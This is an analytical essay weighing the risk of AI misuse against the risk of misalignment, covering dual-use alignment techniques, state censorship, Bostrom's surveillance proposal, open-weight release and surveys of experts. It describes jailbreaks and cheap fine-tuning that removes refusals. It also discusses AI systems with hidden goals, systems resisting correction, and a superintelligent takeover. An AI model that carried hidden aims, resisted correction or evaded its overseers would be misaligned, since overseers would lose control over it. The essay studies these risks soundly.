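Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think some influential alignment techniques, if they work as intended, probably increase the chance of catastrophic misuse, although they call the question speculative. They reason that a completely unaligned system would be very hard to use for a catastrophe because its behaviour is too unpredictable. Alignment techniques make AI useful, including to people who would misuse it.

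Training on human feedback usually aims to make a model helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make the model more useful to poisoners as well as chemists, and only the harmlessness training counteracts this. Users keep finding prompts that bypass that training, and people who can retrain the model can overwrite it cheaply. In a variant called constitutional AI, another AI model judges the answers against written principles, which reduces the need for human judges. Its developers acknowledged that the method also makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

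In representation engineering, researchers identify the pattern of internal activity that goes with a trait such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken it while the model runs. The same method can make a model more honest or more deceptive. For now, only people with access to the model's internals can do this, so the main risk comes from designers, people who steal the weights, and anyone who downloads a model with public weights.

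The two aims conflict most over *corrigibility*, which is people's ability to correct a system after building it. Safety researchers want this because developers will make mistakes, and a system that resists correction could make a mistake permanent. But whoever gains control of a corrigible system can "correct" it toward any goal. A highly capable system with a fixed goal of resisting misuse might refuse to serve a dictator who had captured the laboratory, but it might also refuse to let its original developers correct it if they discovered that they had given it the wrong goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest that researchers look for ways to use fixed goals against misuse without greatly increasing the risk of an AI takeover.

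They are more hopeful about robustness research, which tries to keep a system's behaviour steady when it meets unfamiliar situations or people trying to trick it. This makes the system harder to manipulate without giving anyone a new way to choose its goals. The system still needs good goals to begin with, because nobody could redirect a perfectly robust system with bad ones. They also recommend methods that limit the damage a system can do, like the second line of defence in Google DeepMind's plan.

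#### Censorship as an early case

Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *Position* that this kind of misuse is already happening with current models. According to reports they cite, China's internet regulator requires developers to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model gives "safe" answers, and another 5,000 to 10,000 that the model must decline to answer. About half of the questions it must decline concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Developers can train a model to avoid discussing the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre in the same way they train it to avoid giving instructions for making a bomb.

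A company's owner can do something similar without a government. Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disagreed with from his company's chatbot, Grok. The company apparently did this by adding new hidden instructions to each conversation, some of which also led Grok to praise Hitler. Such a clumsy attempt is easy to notice. Better alignment techniques would make this kind of failure rarer, which would help an owner who wanted to influence users quietly.

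Governments can also censor without alignment techniques. Ball and Hackemann acknowledge this objection and note that China already keeps Western language models out. But a ban only removes a product, while alignment lets a censor offer people a useful chatbot that avoids certain subjects. Shah and colleagues mention as a benefit of their work that techniques for aligning models to arbitrary targets could help governments regulate AI even when the rules are hard to state exactly. Those techniques would be useful to censors as well as to democratic parliaments.

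Ball and Hackemann want alignment research to continue because they consider it necessary for preventing crimes and suicides, and critical if AGI arrives. They want researchers to discuss the potential for misuse openly and developers to disclose their alignment methods, at least to independent auditors. They also want new tests that work without the developer's cooperation and reveal what a model suppresses.

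#### Whether alignment still reduces the total risk

Inchul Yum (2024) argues that progress on alignment probably makes the world less safe overall. Kirk-Giannini replies in *Is Alignment Unsafe?* that Yum's comparison is incomplete. Yum lists harms that aligned AI could do, such as more surveillance and cyberattacks, but many of them depend on general progress in AI and would happen whether or not anyone solved alignment. The list also omits the catastrophe that alignment is supposed to prevent.

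A hypothetical example shows why the omission matters. Suppose that without a new alignment technique there is a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe from misalignment and a 2 per cent chance of one from misuse, with no overlap. The technique reduces the first risk to 4 per cent and raises the second to 5 per cent. A catastrophe from misuse is now more than twice as likely, but the total risk has fallen from 12 per cent to 9 per cent. If the technique instead raised the risk from misuse to 9 per cent, the total would be 13 per cent, which is higher than without the technique.

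Yum suggests that the results of misalignment are often fairly harmless, such as when a translation program garbles a name. Kirk-Giannini answers that people who fear a catastrophe are worried about capable agents that do the wrong thing competently. This seems right, and the attack on Hugging Face makes it harder to treat misalignment as mainly a source of harmless mistakes.

Kirk-Giannini was answering Yum, not Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, who make a weaker claim. They accept that alignment techniques may be worth using even if they always increase the risk of misuse, depending on how large each effect is. Neither side has measured the effects. They disagree partly about which harms require alignment. The Chinese police showed that imperfect AI is good enough for ordinary surveillance, which supports Kirk-Giannini's point. Progress on alignment could matter much more to a regime that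 wanted to replace its soldiers and officials with AI.

Rules for AI companies may avoid the tradeoff more easily than new techniques can. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect both risks to fall if countries and companies race less, if outside experts assess systems before deployment, and if the law makes clear who is liable for harm. None of these measures gives anyone finer control over an AI system's behaviour. But the rules depend on a government willing to apply them fairly, including to its own agencies.

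### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

Measures against misuse can also conflict with one another, because the power to stop one person's attack may be a power that another wants to abuse. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom examines an extreme case. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people can't put a drawn ball back.

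Making a nuclear bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, some metal and a battery had been enough. Secrecy would eventually have failed, since other physicists would have rediscovered the method. Governments could have tried to confiscate glass and batteries, but some people would have hidden theirs, and a few of them would have destroyed cities. He thinks humanity avoided this only because physics happened to make nuclear bombs hard to build.

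Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing even the worst crimes, and the world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

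Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade. Humanity could recover from that, so the hypothesis could be true without any existential catastrophe. He leaves open whether it is true, but thinks it is unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Nielsen connects the hypothesis with artificial superintelligence, which could quickly discover destructive technologies that people might otherwise find only after centuries, or never. A well-aligned system might refuse to help, but he doubts this would be enough once many groups could build their own systems. Some of those groups, including armed forces, would not accept a system that withheld dangerous truths from them.

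#### Surveillance as protection

Bostrom thinks a general solution to technologies that let individuals cause mass destruction would need extremely effective "preventive policing". He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a neck tag fitted with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that monitoring the whole world at about $140 per person per year would cost less than 1 per cent of global economic output.

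Bostrom suggests that halving the number of people who want mass destruction might reduce the risk they pose by only 5 or 10 per cent. He treats it as roughly equally likely that the technology would let one person kill a million people, a hundred million, or everyone. If one attacker can kill everyone, a world with 4,000 potential attackers is hardly safer than one with 8,000.

By the same figures, the system would also be intrusive. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction and could not be deterred, or at least 8,000 of the world's eight billion people. If the AI caught all of them but wrongly flagged one innocent person in 10,000, it would flag about 800,000 innocent people, or a hundred for every real attacker. Bostrom expects that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support locking up about that many innocent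 people per attacker.

Suppose that a trustworthy government builds the surveillance system, and it works. Nobody can then prepare a bioweapon or organise an opposition party unobserved. A later leader who wants to crush the opposition can use the existing cameras and only has to change what the AI treats as suspicious. The people who built the system didn't misuse AI, but they gave him most of what he needs for social control.

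Bostrom also warns that better methods of social control could protect despotic regimes from rebellion, and that if a harmful ideology captured a world government it could be "game over for political progress". One possible compromise is to build the system in advance but leave most of it unused until a black ball appears, because building it afterwards might take years when only days were available. He admits that even a system on standby could make oppression more likely, and he gives no overall verdict on whether the protection is worth the danger.

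Surveillance would not stop every kind of devastation. If a new weapon gave a decisive advantage to whichever country attacked first, watching private citizens would not remove countries' reason to attack. Bostrom's answer to this problem is strong global governance, which one dominant superpower could in theory provide by imposing its will on everyone else. But Caplan feared political unification most. Combined with universal surveillance, it could make stable totalitarianism possible.

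Watching everyone could raise or lower *r*. Such a system could discover a reckless AI project as well as a terrorist's laboratory, so it might also prevent some catastrophes that nobody intended. But it would depend on AI to interpret the recordings, and a misaligned AI in that position would have almost complete information about the people who might try to stop it.

#### Objections to the argument for surveillance

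The essay *On the vulnerable world hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that we need not assume technological development will continue. Bostrom can answer the first objection for the most destructive technologies, because a single attacker would be enough to cause a catastrophe, but the objection is stronger for less destructive ones. On the second, he agrees up to a point that people can choose not to develop a technology. He recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, but he doesn't think this could deal with every threat.

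The case for watching everyone depends on a technology being both extremely destructive and easy to use with common materials. If it still needs rare equipment or expert staff, governments can control those instead. Bostrom himself suggests checking the backgrounds of people who work in certain biological laboratories, and having a few closely monitored companies supply synthetic DNA so that customers don't own the machines that make it. These measures give the state much less power over ordinary people. But they concentrate control in a small number of organisations, as also happens when a few companies keep the most powerful AI models to themselves.

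### Open and restricted release

A developer can publish a model's weights for anyone to download, or keep them private and let customers use the model over the internet. Keeping them private makes most of the measures in the table possible, because the developer can vet customers, monitor them and cut off those who misuse the model. Once the weights are public, anyone can disable these protections. For example, Anderljung and Hazell note that users could disable the safety filter in early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion by deleting a few lines of code.

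Trained refusals are not much harder to remove. According to Nielsen, the biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars' worth of further training made an openly available model far more helpful for producing pandemic agents. Esvelt concluded that releasing the weights of more capable future models, however well safeguarded, would spread the ability to acquire biological weapons. Developers also can't recall a published model if they later find it is dangerous. This applies to misalignment too, since well-meaning people might go on running copies with a hidden fault.

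The first argument for releasing model weights openly is that withholding them leaves power with the developers who hold them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe the concentration of powerful AI in a few hands as a crucial factor in catastrophic misuse. They add that, for now, widely available models help independent and poorly funded researchers study alignment and safety. Outsiders who can examine a model's internals don't have to rely on the developer's account of it.

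Ball and Hackemann also argue that AI is easier for a government to censor if most people get it from a handful of companies, because the government has fewer companies to pressure. A company might also apply the strictest country's rules to all its users to avoid the cost of making separate versions. They therefore want many competing models, for the same reason that a country needs more than one newspaper. They also describe a libertarian view in which *jailbreaks*, or prompts that get round a model's refusals, help protect freedom, since a prompt that gets bomb-making instructions out of one chatbot might get banned history out of another.

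Competition does not necessarily require open weights. Ten companies that kept their weights private could still offer people a choice of chatbots, and each could monitor its own customers. But all ten might be in the same country and have to obey its government. That government could not easily withdraw an open-weight model that people everywhere had already downloaded. Competition between developers can also turn into a race that makes both risks worse, a danger that Ball and Hackemann say little about.

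Open weights help repressive governments too. A state that couldn't train a good model could download one, remove its refusals and use it to read its citizens' messages. Open release therefore protects people better against a developer or government that would otherwise have a monopoly than against a government that already has a police force and plenty of computers.

The balance also depends on what the model can do. If a model adds little to what a terrorist can already find, the benefits of openness seem to outweigh the danger. If it could guide an amateur through making a pandemic virus, a single malicious user might be enough to start a pandemic, and Esvelt's argument for keeping the weights private is very strong. But a model that capable would also give its owner unusual power. Keeping its weights private would be much safer if outsiders could inspect how the owner used it and no single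 company or government controlled all such models.

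## How much of the risk misuse accounts for

Let *m* be the probability that misuse of AI would cause an existential catastrophe, and *a* the probability that misaligned AI would cause one without anyone misusing it. If these two routes are independent, humanity escapes only by avoiding both, so

total risk = 1 − (1 − *m*)(1 − *a*).

If, to use invented figures, *m* is 6 per cent and *a* is 8 per cent, the chance of avoiding both is 0.94 × 0.92, or about 86.5 per cent, so the total risk is about 13.5 per cent. (Adding 6 and 8 gives 14 because it counts twice the cases in which both would have happened.) Ending misuse would leave a risk of 8 per cent. But if the measures that ended it also made misalignment more dangerous, as worldwide surveillance run by AI might, and raised *a* to 10 per cent, they would reduce the total risk by only about a quarter, to 10 per cent.

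The result is very different for someone who thinks catastrophic misalignment is highly unlikely. If *a* is 0.2 per cent and *m* remains 6 per cent, the total is about 6.2 per cent, and ending misuse removes roughly 97 per cent of it. That person can reasonably call preventing misuse nearly sufficient, although 0.2 per cent is still twenty times Ord's rough estimate of natural risk over a century.

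In each example, preventing misuse leaves a risk of *a*, however large *m* was. The fact that terrorists and dictators are dangerous therefore doesn't show that stopping them would be enough, but it matters a great deal to the priority reading.

Misuse and misalignment are probably not independent risks, since fast progress and fierce competition would make both more likely. In the extreme case, misalignment would ruin humanity in every future in which misuse would. The total risk is then 8 per cent, and ending misuse alone would not reduce it. If the two never coincide, the total is 14 per cent.

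### What experts have said about the shares

Surveys rarely cover how the risk divides between causes, but Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) asked about this in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. In August 2020 they wrote to 135 researchers working on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They asked the researchers to suppose that AI had already led to an existential catastrophe, then give the probability that each of five scenarios was responsible, with a sixth option for anything else.

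One of the five scenarios was intentional misuse, and another was a war between people, made worse by AI. The other three involved misaligned AI: a single hostile system taking over the world, many systems that developers had accidentally trained to seek influence taking over together, and AI pursuing goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about.

The median answer for each of the five scenarios was between 10 and 12.5 per cent of the risk, so misuse in the ordinary sense got roughly a tenth. The median respondent gave the three misalignment scenarios a combined 50 per cent. War is hard to assign to either category, because some wars start from aggression and others from fear.

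The respondents had little confidence in these answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (numbers picked at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair dice roll). For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70 per cent or more. Clarke and colleagues advise readers to treat the results cautiously, partly because the scenarios can overlap. The survey also predates ChatGPT by two years, and most respondents worked at organisations that already took existential risk seriously.

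AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveys many more people but doesn't ask them what share of the risk comes from misuse. Its latest survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026 and reports answers given in December 2024 by people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Their median probability that AI will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in the 2023 survey, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio.

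That question does not specify the cause. It is also unclear whether a permanent dictatorship would count as disempowerment of the human species, since at least one human would still have great power, so two researchers who expected the same future could have given different answers.

The survey also asked how much concern particular scenarios over the next thirty years deserve. One was that "authoritarian rulers use AI to control their population", in the wording TIME (2024) quoted from the 2023 round. Portfolio reports that in the latest round, between 69 and 72 per cent of researchers thought this scenario deserved substantial or extreme concern, and a similar proportion thought the same about dangerous groups obtaining tools such as engineered viruses. 46 per cent thought so about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

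The responses suggest much more concern about misuse than about misalignment, but they don't measure how much each contributes to existential risk. A researcher might be extremely concerned about oppression that is nearly certain but eventually ends, and less concerned about an extinction that is unlikely. The scenario that worried the most respondents, at 83 per cent, was AI making it easier to spread false information such as deepfakes, though presumably few of them thought deepfakes were more likely than an engineered virus to end humanity.

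*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, has the same limitation. It reports which three of 24 risks each expert was most concerned about for 2025 to 2030, and five years is too short for many of the routes to existential catastrophe that people worry about. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 per cent of the experts, and the centralisation of power came second, at 23.5 per cent.

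Forecasts of political decline come a little closer to measuring *m*. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts gave a roughly 25 per cent chance that two more of the eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. This would be a disaster for hundreds of millions of people, but the forecast does not cover whether the regimes would be permanent.

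Shlegeris says AI-enabled totalitarianism is at least a tenth as important as the risks he works on, which is also consistent with many different values for misuse's share of the risk. If importance meant probability, and *a* were 8 per cent, totalitarianism would account for at least 0.8 per cent. But totalitarianism is only one kind of misuse, and importance might also include how bad an outcome is.

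#### Why these figures are weak evidence

Forecasters usually earn trust by being right about similar events, but AI has never caused an existential catastrophe, so they have no such record here. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also lists general problems with expert surveys: answers shift with the wording of a question, the people who reply may differ from those who don't, and an earlier number can pull later answers towards it. Only about 10 per cent of the people AI Impacts invited in 2024 responded. Portfolio adds that staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less.

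Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports objections to how the 2023 survey framed its extinction question, and a complaint that speculation about the future distracts from harms such as discrimination and lost privacy. Grace defends the survey in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, writing that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust its methods are. Better methods would not remove the disagreement among researchers. A quarter of those in the 2024 survey put the risk at 1 per cent or less, and another quarter put it at 25 per cent or more. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, concludes from this that the field can't agree on anything, so an outsider has no consensus to rely on.

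AI systems give much more uniform answers, but these are even weaker evidence. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question and had them choose the most likely main cause from the four that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. They chose rogue AI in 88 per cent of answers and malicious use in almost none. Kauk does not regard these as independent judgements, since they probably reflect published surveys and other human writing about AI. Because the models had to choose one cause, their answers also don't show how much of the risk they would assign to each. A model that assigned 35 per cent of the risk to rogue AI and 30 per cent to malicious use would name rogue AI every time.

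It makes more sense to look at people's reasons for ranking one danger above the other, because some of those reasons can be checked.

### Putting human power first

Nielsen thinks the power of superintelligence matters more than who or what wields it. He worries about a "recipe for ruin", a cheap, easily made technology that could end humanity. Nobody knows of one yet, but he describes some candidates. Mirror bacteria would be made of mirror images of normal molecules, and some scientists fear that immune systems would not recognise them. Several researchers who had been working towards such organisms have publicly stopped. Ted Taylor, a leading designer of American nuclear weapons, believed there was a way to make a bomb that was "so simple that I just don't want to describe it".

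Nielsen uses fire to show that something cheap can be very destructive, which some people find hard to believe. One person can start a fire for nothing, yet by the estimate he cites, the United States spent $273 billion on fire protection in 2014 and still lost $55 billion to fire.

Nielsen doesn't accept that he is simply ranking misuse above misalignment, because he thinks work on one affects the other. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Christiano began developing in the mid-2010s to align AI. It made ChatGPT polite enough to become a very successful product, and that success helped start the race to build superintelligence. Research meant to lower *a* may therefore have brought both *a* and *m* closer. Nielsen also expects AI companies to pay for alignment anyway, since customers want products that behave. He recommends that people who care about safety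 work on things the market doesn't pay for, such as better governance, defences outside the companies, or a slowdown.

Byrnes, a colleague of Nielsen's, objected that a single superintelligence might end up in control of everything, in which case its aims would determine the future and alignment would be the goal after all. Nielsen replied that alignment would still be only one part of making AI safe, and that plenty of people are working on it. He thinks alignment research has probably hastened the arrival of superintelligence but made it less likely that there will be only one, and he calls the issue "genuinely very complicated".

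His assumption that the market will supply enough alignment seems doubtful. Companies have commercial reasons to remove faults that customers notice, such as rudeness or a habit of exceeding instructions. But a hidden aim that affects behaviour only once the system can no longer be corrected would lose a company no sales beforehand, so the market gives companies little reason to look for the kind of misalignment most likely to pose an existential risk.

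#### The argument from timing

*Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk* argues that misuse takes priority over misalignment because it will come first. According to the post, people will have a slightly weaker system, "AGI-1", before anyone builds AGI, and some of them will use it to do harm. Humanity will face misaligned AGI only if it survives that period.

The post applies this to an estimate by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, which put the chance of an existential catastrophe from loss of control at 15 per cent if AGI arrives by 2070. According to the post, the estimate makes sense only as the risk that remains if humanity has survived deliberate misuse. That is the same formula in another form, since 1 − (1 − *m*)(1 − *a*) equals *m* + (1 − *m*)*a*, where the second term covers only the futures that misuse has not already ruined.

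In the discussion below the post, the author suggests that the overall risk from misalignment is "well below 5%". If earlier misuse were the only reason for lowering the figure from 15% to below 5%, *m* would have to be above two thirds. But the author has other reasons for the lower figure. Learning to prevent misuse might make alignment easier, or the difficulty of preventing it might lead governments to slow AI research.

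One reader replied that misuse can keep humanity from reaching the later problem only if it causes an existential catastrophe, and that he did not expect this from the misuse of systems below superintelligence. The author answered that somebody will tell each new model to become superintelligent and destroy humanity. The reader thought that such an order would start to work only shortly before a misaligned system could do the same unprompted, so preventing this kind of misuse would gain little time. His reply answers that example well but is less convincing for engineered pandemics, which might need only a malicious person and a competent AI assistant.

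The post also makes one of the few direct arguments that preventing misuse would be close to sufficient. It claims that if developers can stop an AGI from doing harm when a cunning adversary orders it to, they have "almost certainly" stopped it from doing harm that nobody ordered. Another reader objected that developers first have to make sure a system doesn't do harm on its own, which is the alignment problem, before they can build one that never does harm on anyone's orders. The post's claim may be true of a system with perfectly reliable values, but it isn't true of background checks and account bans, which don't affect a system's aims.

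### Putting misalignment first

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, by contrast, consider misuse the smaller danger. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would have aims that nobody chose and nobody could correct afterwards. The builder's intentions would therefore make no difference. A tyrant could not misuse such a system for long, because it would not obey him.

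Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the death of everyone on Earth "the most likely outcome" in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. If he is right, *a* is more than half, and ending misuse would leave most of the danger in place. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes Christiano as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. This claim is much weaker than Soares's, but most people who hold the threshold reading would still consider a meaningful risk too high.

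Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that predictions of doom are not falsifiable, as scientific claims have to be. This is a fair complaint about a forecast with few details, but the claim that *a* is close to zero is no easier to test. Some of the assumptions behind the forecast, such as that training can produce aims nobody intended, can be tested by experiment.

Eric Xing, a machine learning professor who also has a doctorate in microbiology, doubts that AI could kill everyone with a virus. He told Scripps News that even a well-designed virus would still have to be manufactured, and that one wrong temperature or one step out of order can ruin the result. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project thinks a clever enough AI could trick a person into doing the laboratory work, and Soares suggests it might use an automated laboratory. Neither suggestion makes the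 work easier. But Xing's point also applies to a terrorist who asks an AI for help, because the terrorist would have to carry out the same steps. It therefore lowers both *m* and *a*, and doesn't support ranking misuse first.

The better reply to Yudkowsky and Soares is that they are too confident. Their conclusion requires that someone builds such a system, that its aims go wrong, that those aims lead it to act against humanity, and that nobody can stop it. Someone who gives each of these an 80 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it, ends up at about 41 per cent. That is an enormous risk, but it isn't "most likely", and misuse could still account for much of the total risk. Being nearly certain of the conclusion requires being nearly certain of every step, and the evidence available in 2026 does not justify that for the last two.

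Yudkowsky and Soares are writing about superintelligence, but weaker systems can already help people do harm. Someone could fully agree with them about what will happen if anyone builds superintelligence and still think misuse is the larger danger until someone does.

### What would remain if both were solved

Even if someone knew how to align AI, developers might not all do it. A commenter on *Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk* imagined receiving an alien program that could align any AGI, in a world where people were otherwise unchanged. A company racing to build a superintelligence that maximises its profits would have no reason to let a stranger install the program. Finding out what risk would remain without misalignment or misuse therefore requires a stronger assumption, that every powerful AI system does what its developer or deployer wants and that nobody uses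 AI to cause harm on purpose.

The formula then needs a third probability, *s*, for catastrophes that involve neither misuse nor misalignment:

total risk = 1 − (1 − *m*)(1 − *a*)(1 − *s*).

If *s* is 1 per cent and the other invented figures are unchanged, ending misuse leaves a risk of about 8.9 per cent, and ending misalignment as well leaves 1 per cent. Some structural pressures, such as racing, also raise *m* and *a*, and *s* doesn't include those effects.

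War could contribute to *s*. In Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example, a state strikes first because AI has made its nuclear forces easier to find. Its government would be killing people on purpose, but not by using AI.

AI Impacts also explains that competition selects for whatever behaviour survives best, which may be bad for everyone involved, and that AI may intensify this competition. For example, two rival companies might both prefer to have managers review every major decision their AI systems make. But if review takes a day and one company stops doing it, the other loses its customers unless it stops too. Both end up without review, even though their AI systems are obedient and neither company wished anyone harm.

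#### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends this idea to whole societies. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Employers pay wages because they need workers, and governments listen to citizens partly because they depend on them for taxes and soldiers. As AI becomes better and cheaper at the work people do, this need disappears, and people lose the influence it gave them.

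The losses can reinforce one another. A government that gets most of its revenue from automated companies has more reason to listen to those companies and less to listen to voters. The companies can then get laws passed that suit automated business, and they can pay for media that make those laws popular. None of this requires an AI system to plot against anyone. If people eventually had too little economic or political power to reverse the process, the result would be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's and Ord's definitions. A dictator who replaced his soldiers with robots would also stop depending on people, but he would do so deliberately.

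The pressure to compete would remain even if people saw this coming. The most obvious objection is that aligned AI could warn them, explain which laws to support and help them organise. That would be a great advantage over earlier generations, but people have understood the causes of climate change for decades, and each country still has an incentive to let the others bear the cost of stopping it.

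People can also have influence when their work isn't needed. Pensioners vote and own shares, and Norway has remained democratic although much of its public wealth comes from oil. These examples are encouraging, but pensioners live in societies that still need workers, and Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil. There has never been a country in which almost nobody's work was needed, so it is hard to know how long votes and property rights would last in one.

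A more serious difficulty is that if every system obeys its owner, the owners still have power, so humanity as a whole has not lost it. Most people might have lost it, which would be a terrible injustice, and it would be misuse if the owners excluded them deliberately. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that even the owners might lose real power, because an owner could keep the legal right to overrule an AI manager but be unable to use it without losing to competitors who let their AI decide. That is plausible for a company in a crowded market, but less so for a government or a monopoly, which could survive being slower.

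Gradual change would at least give people time to use the votes, money and jobs they still had in the early stages. They could tax automated companies, share out ownership or require human decisions in government. But they might not act early enough, because the first stages might look like prosperity. Many of the researchers in the 2020 survey evidently thought the familiar list of dangers was incomplete. They gave "other scenarios" a median of 20 per cent, more than any of the five named ones, and most of the alternatives they described had never appeared in public.
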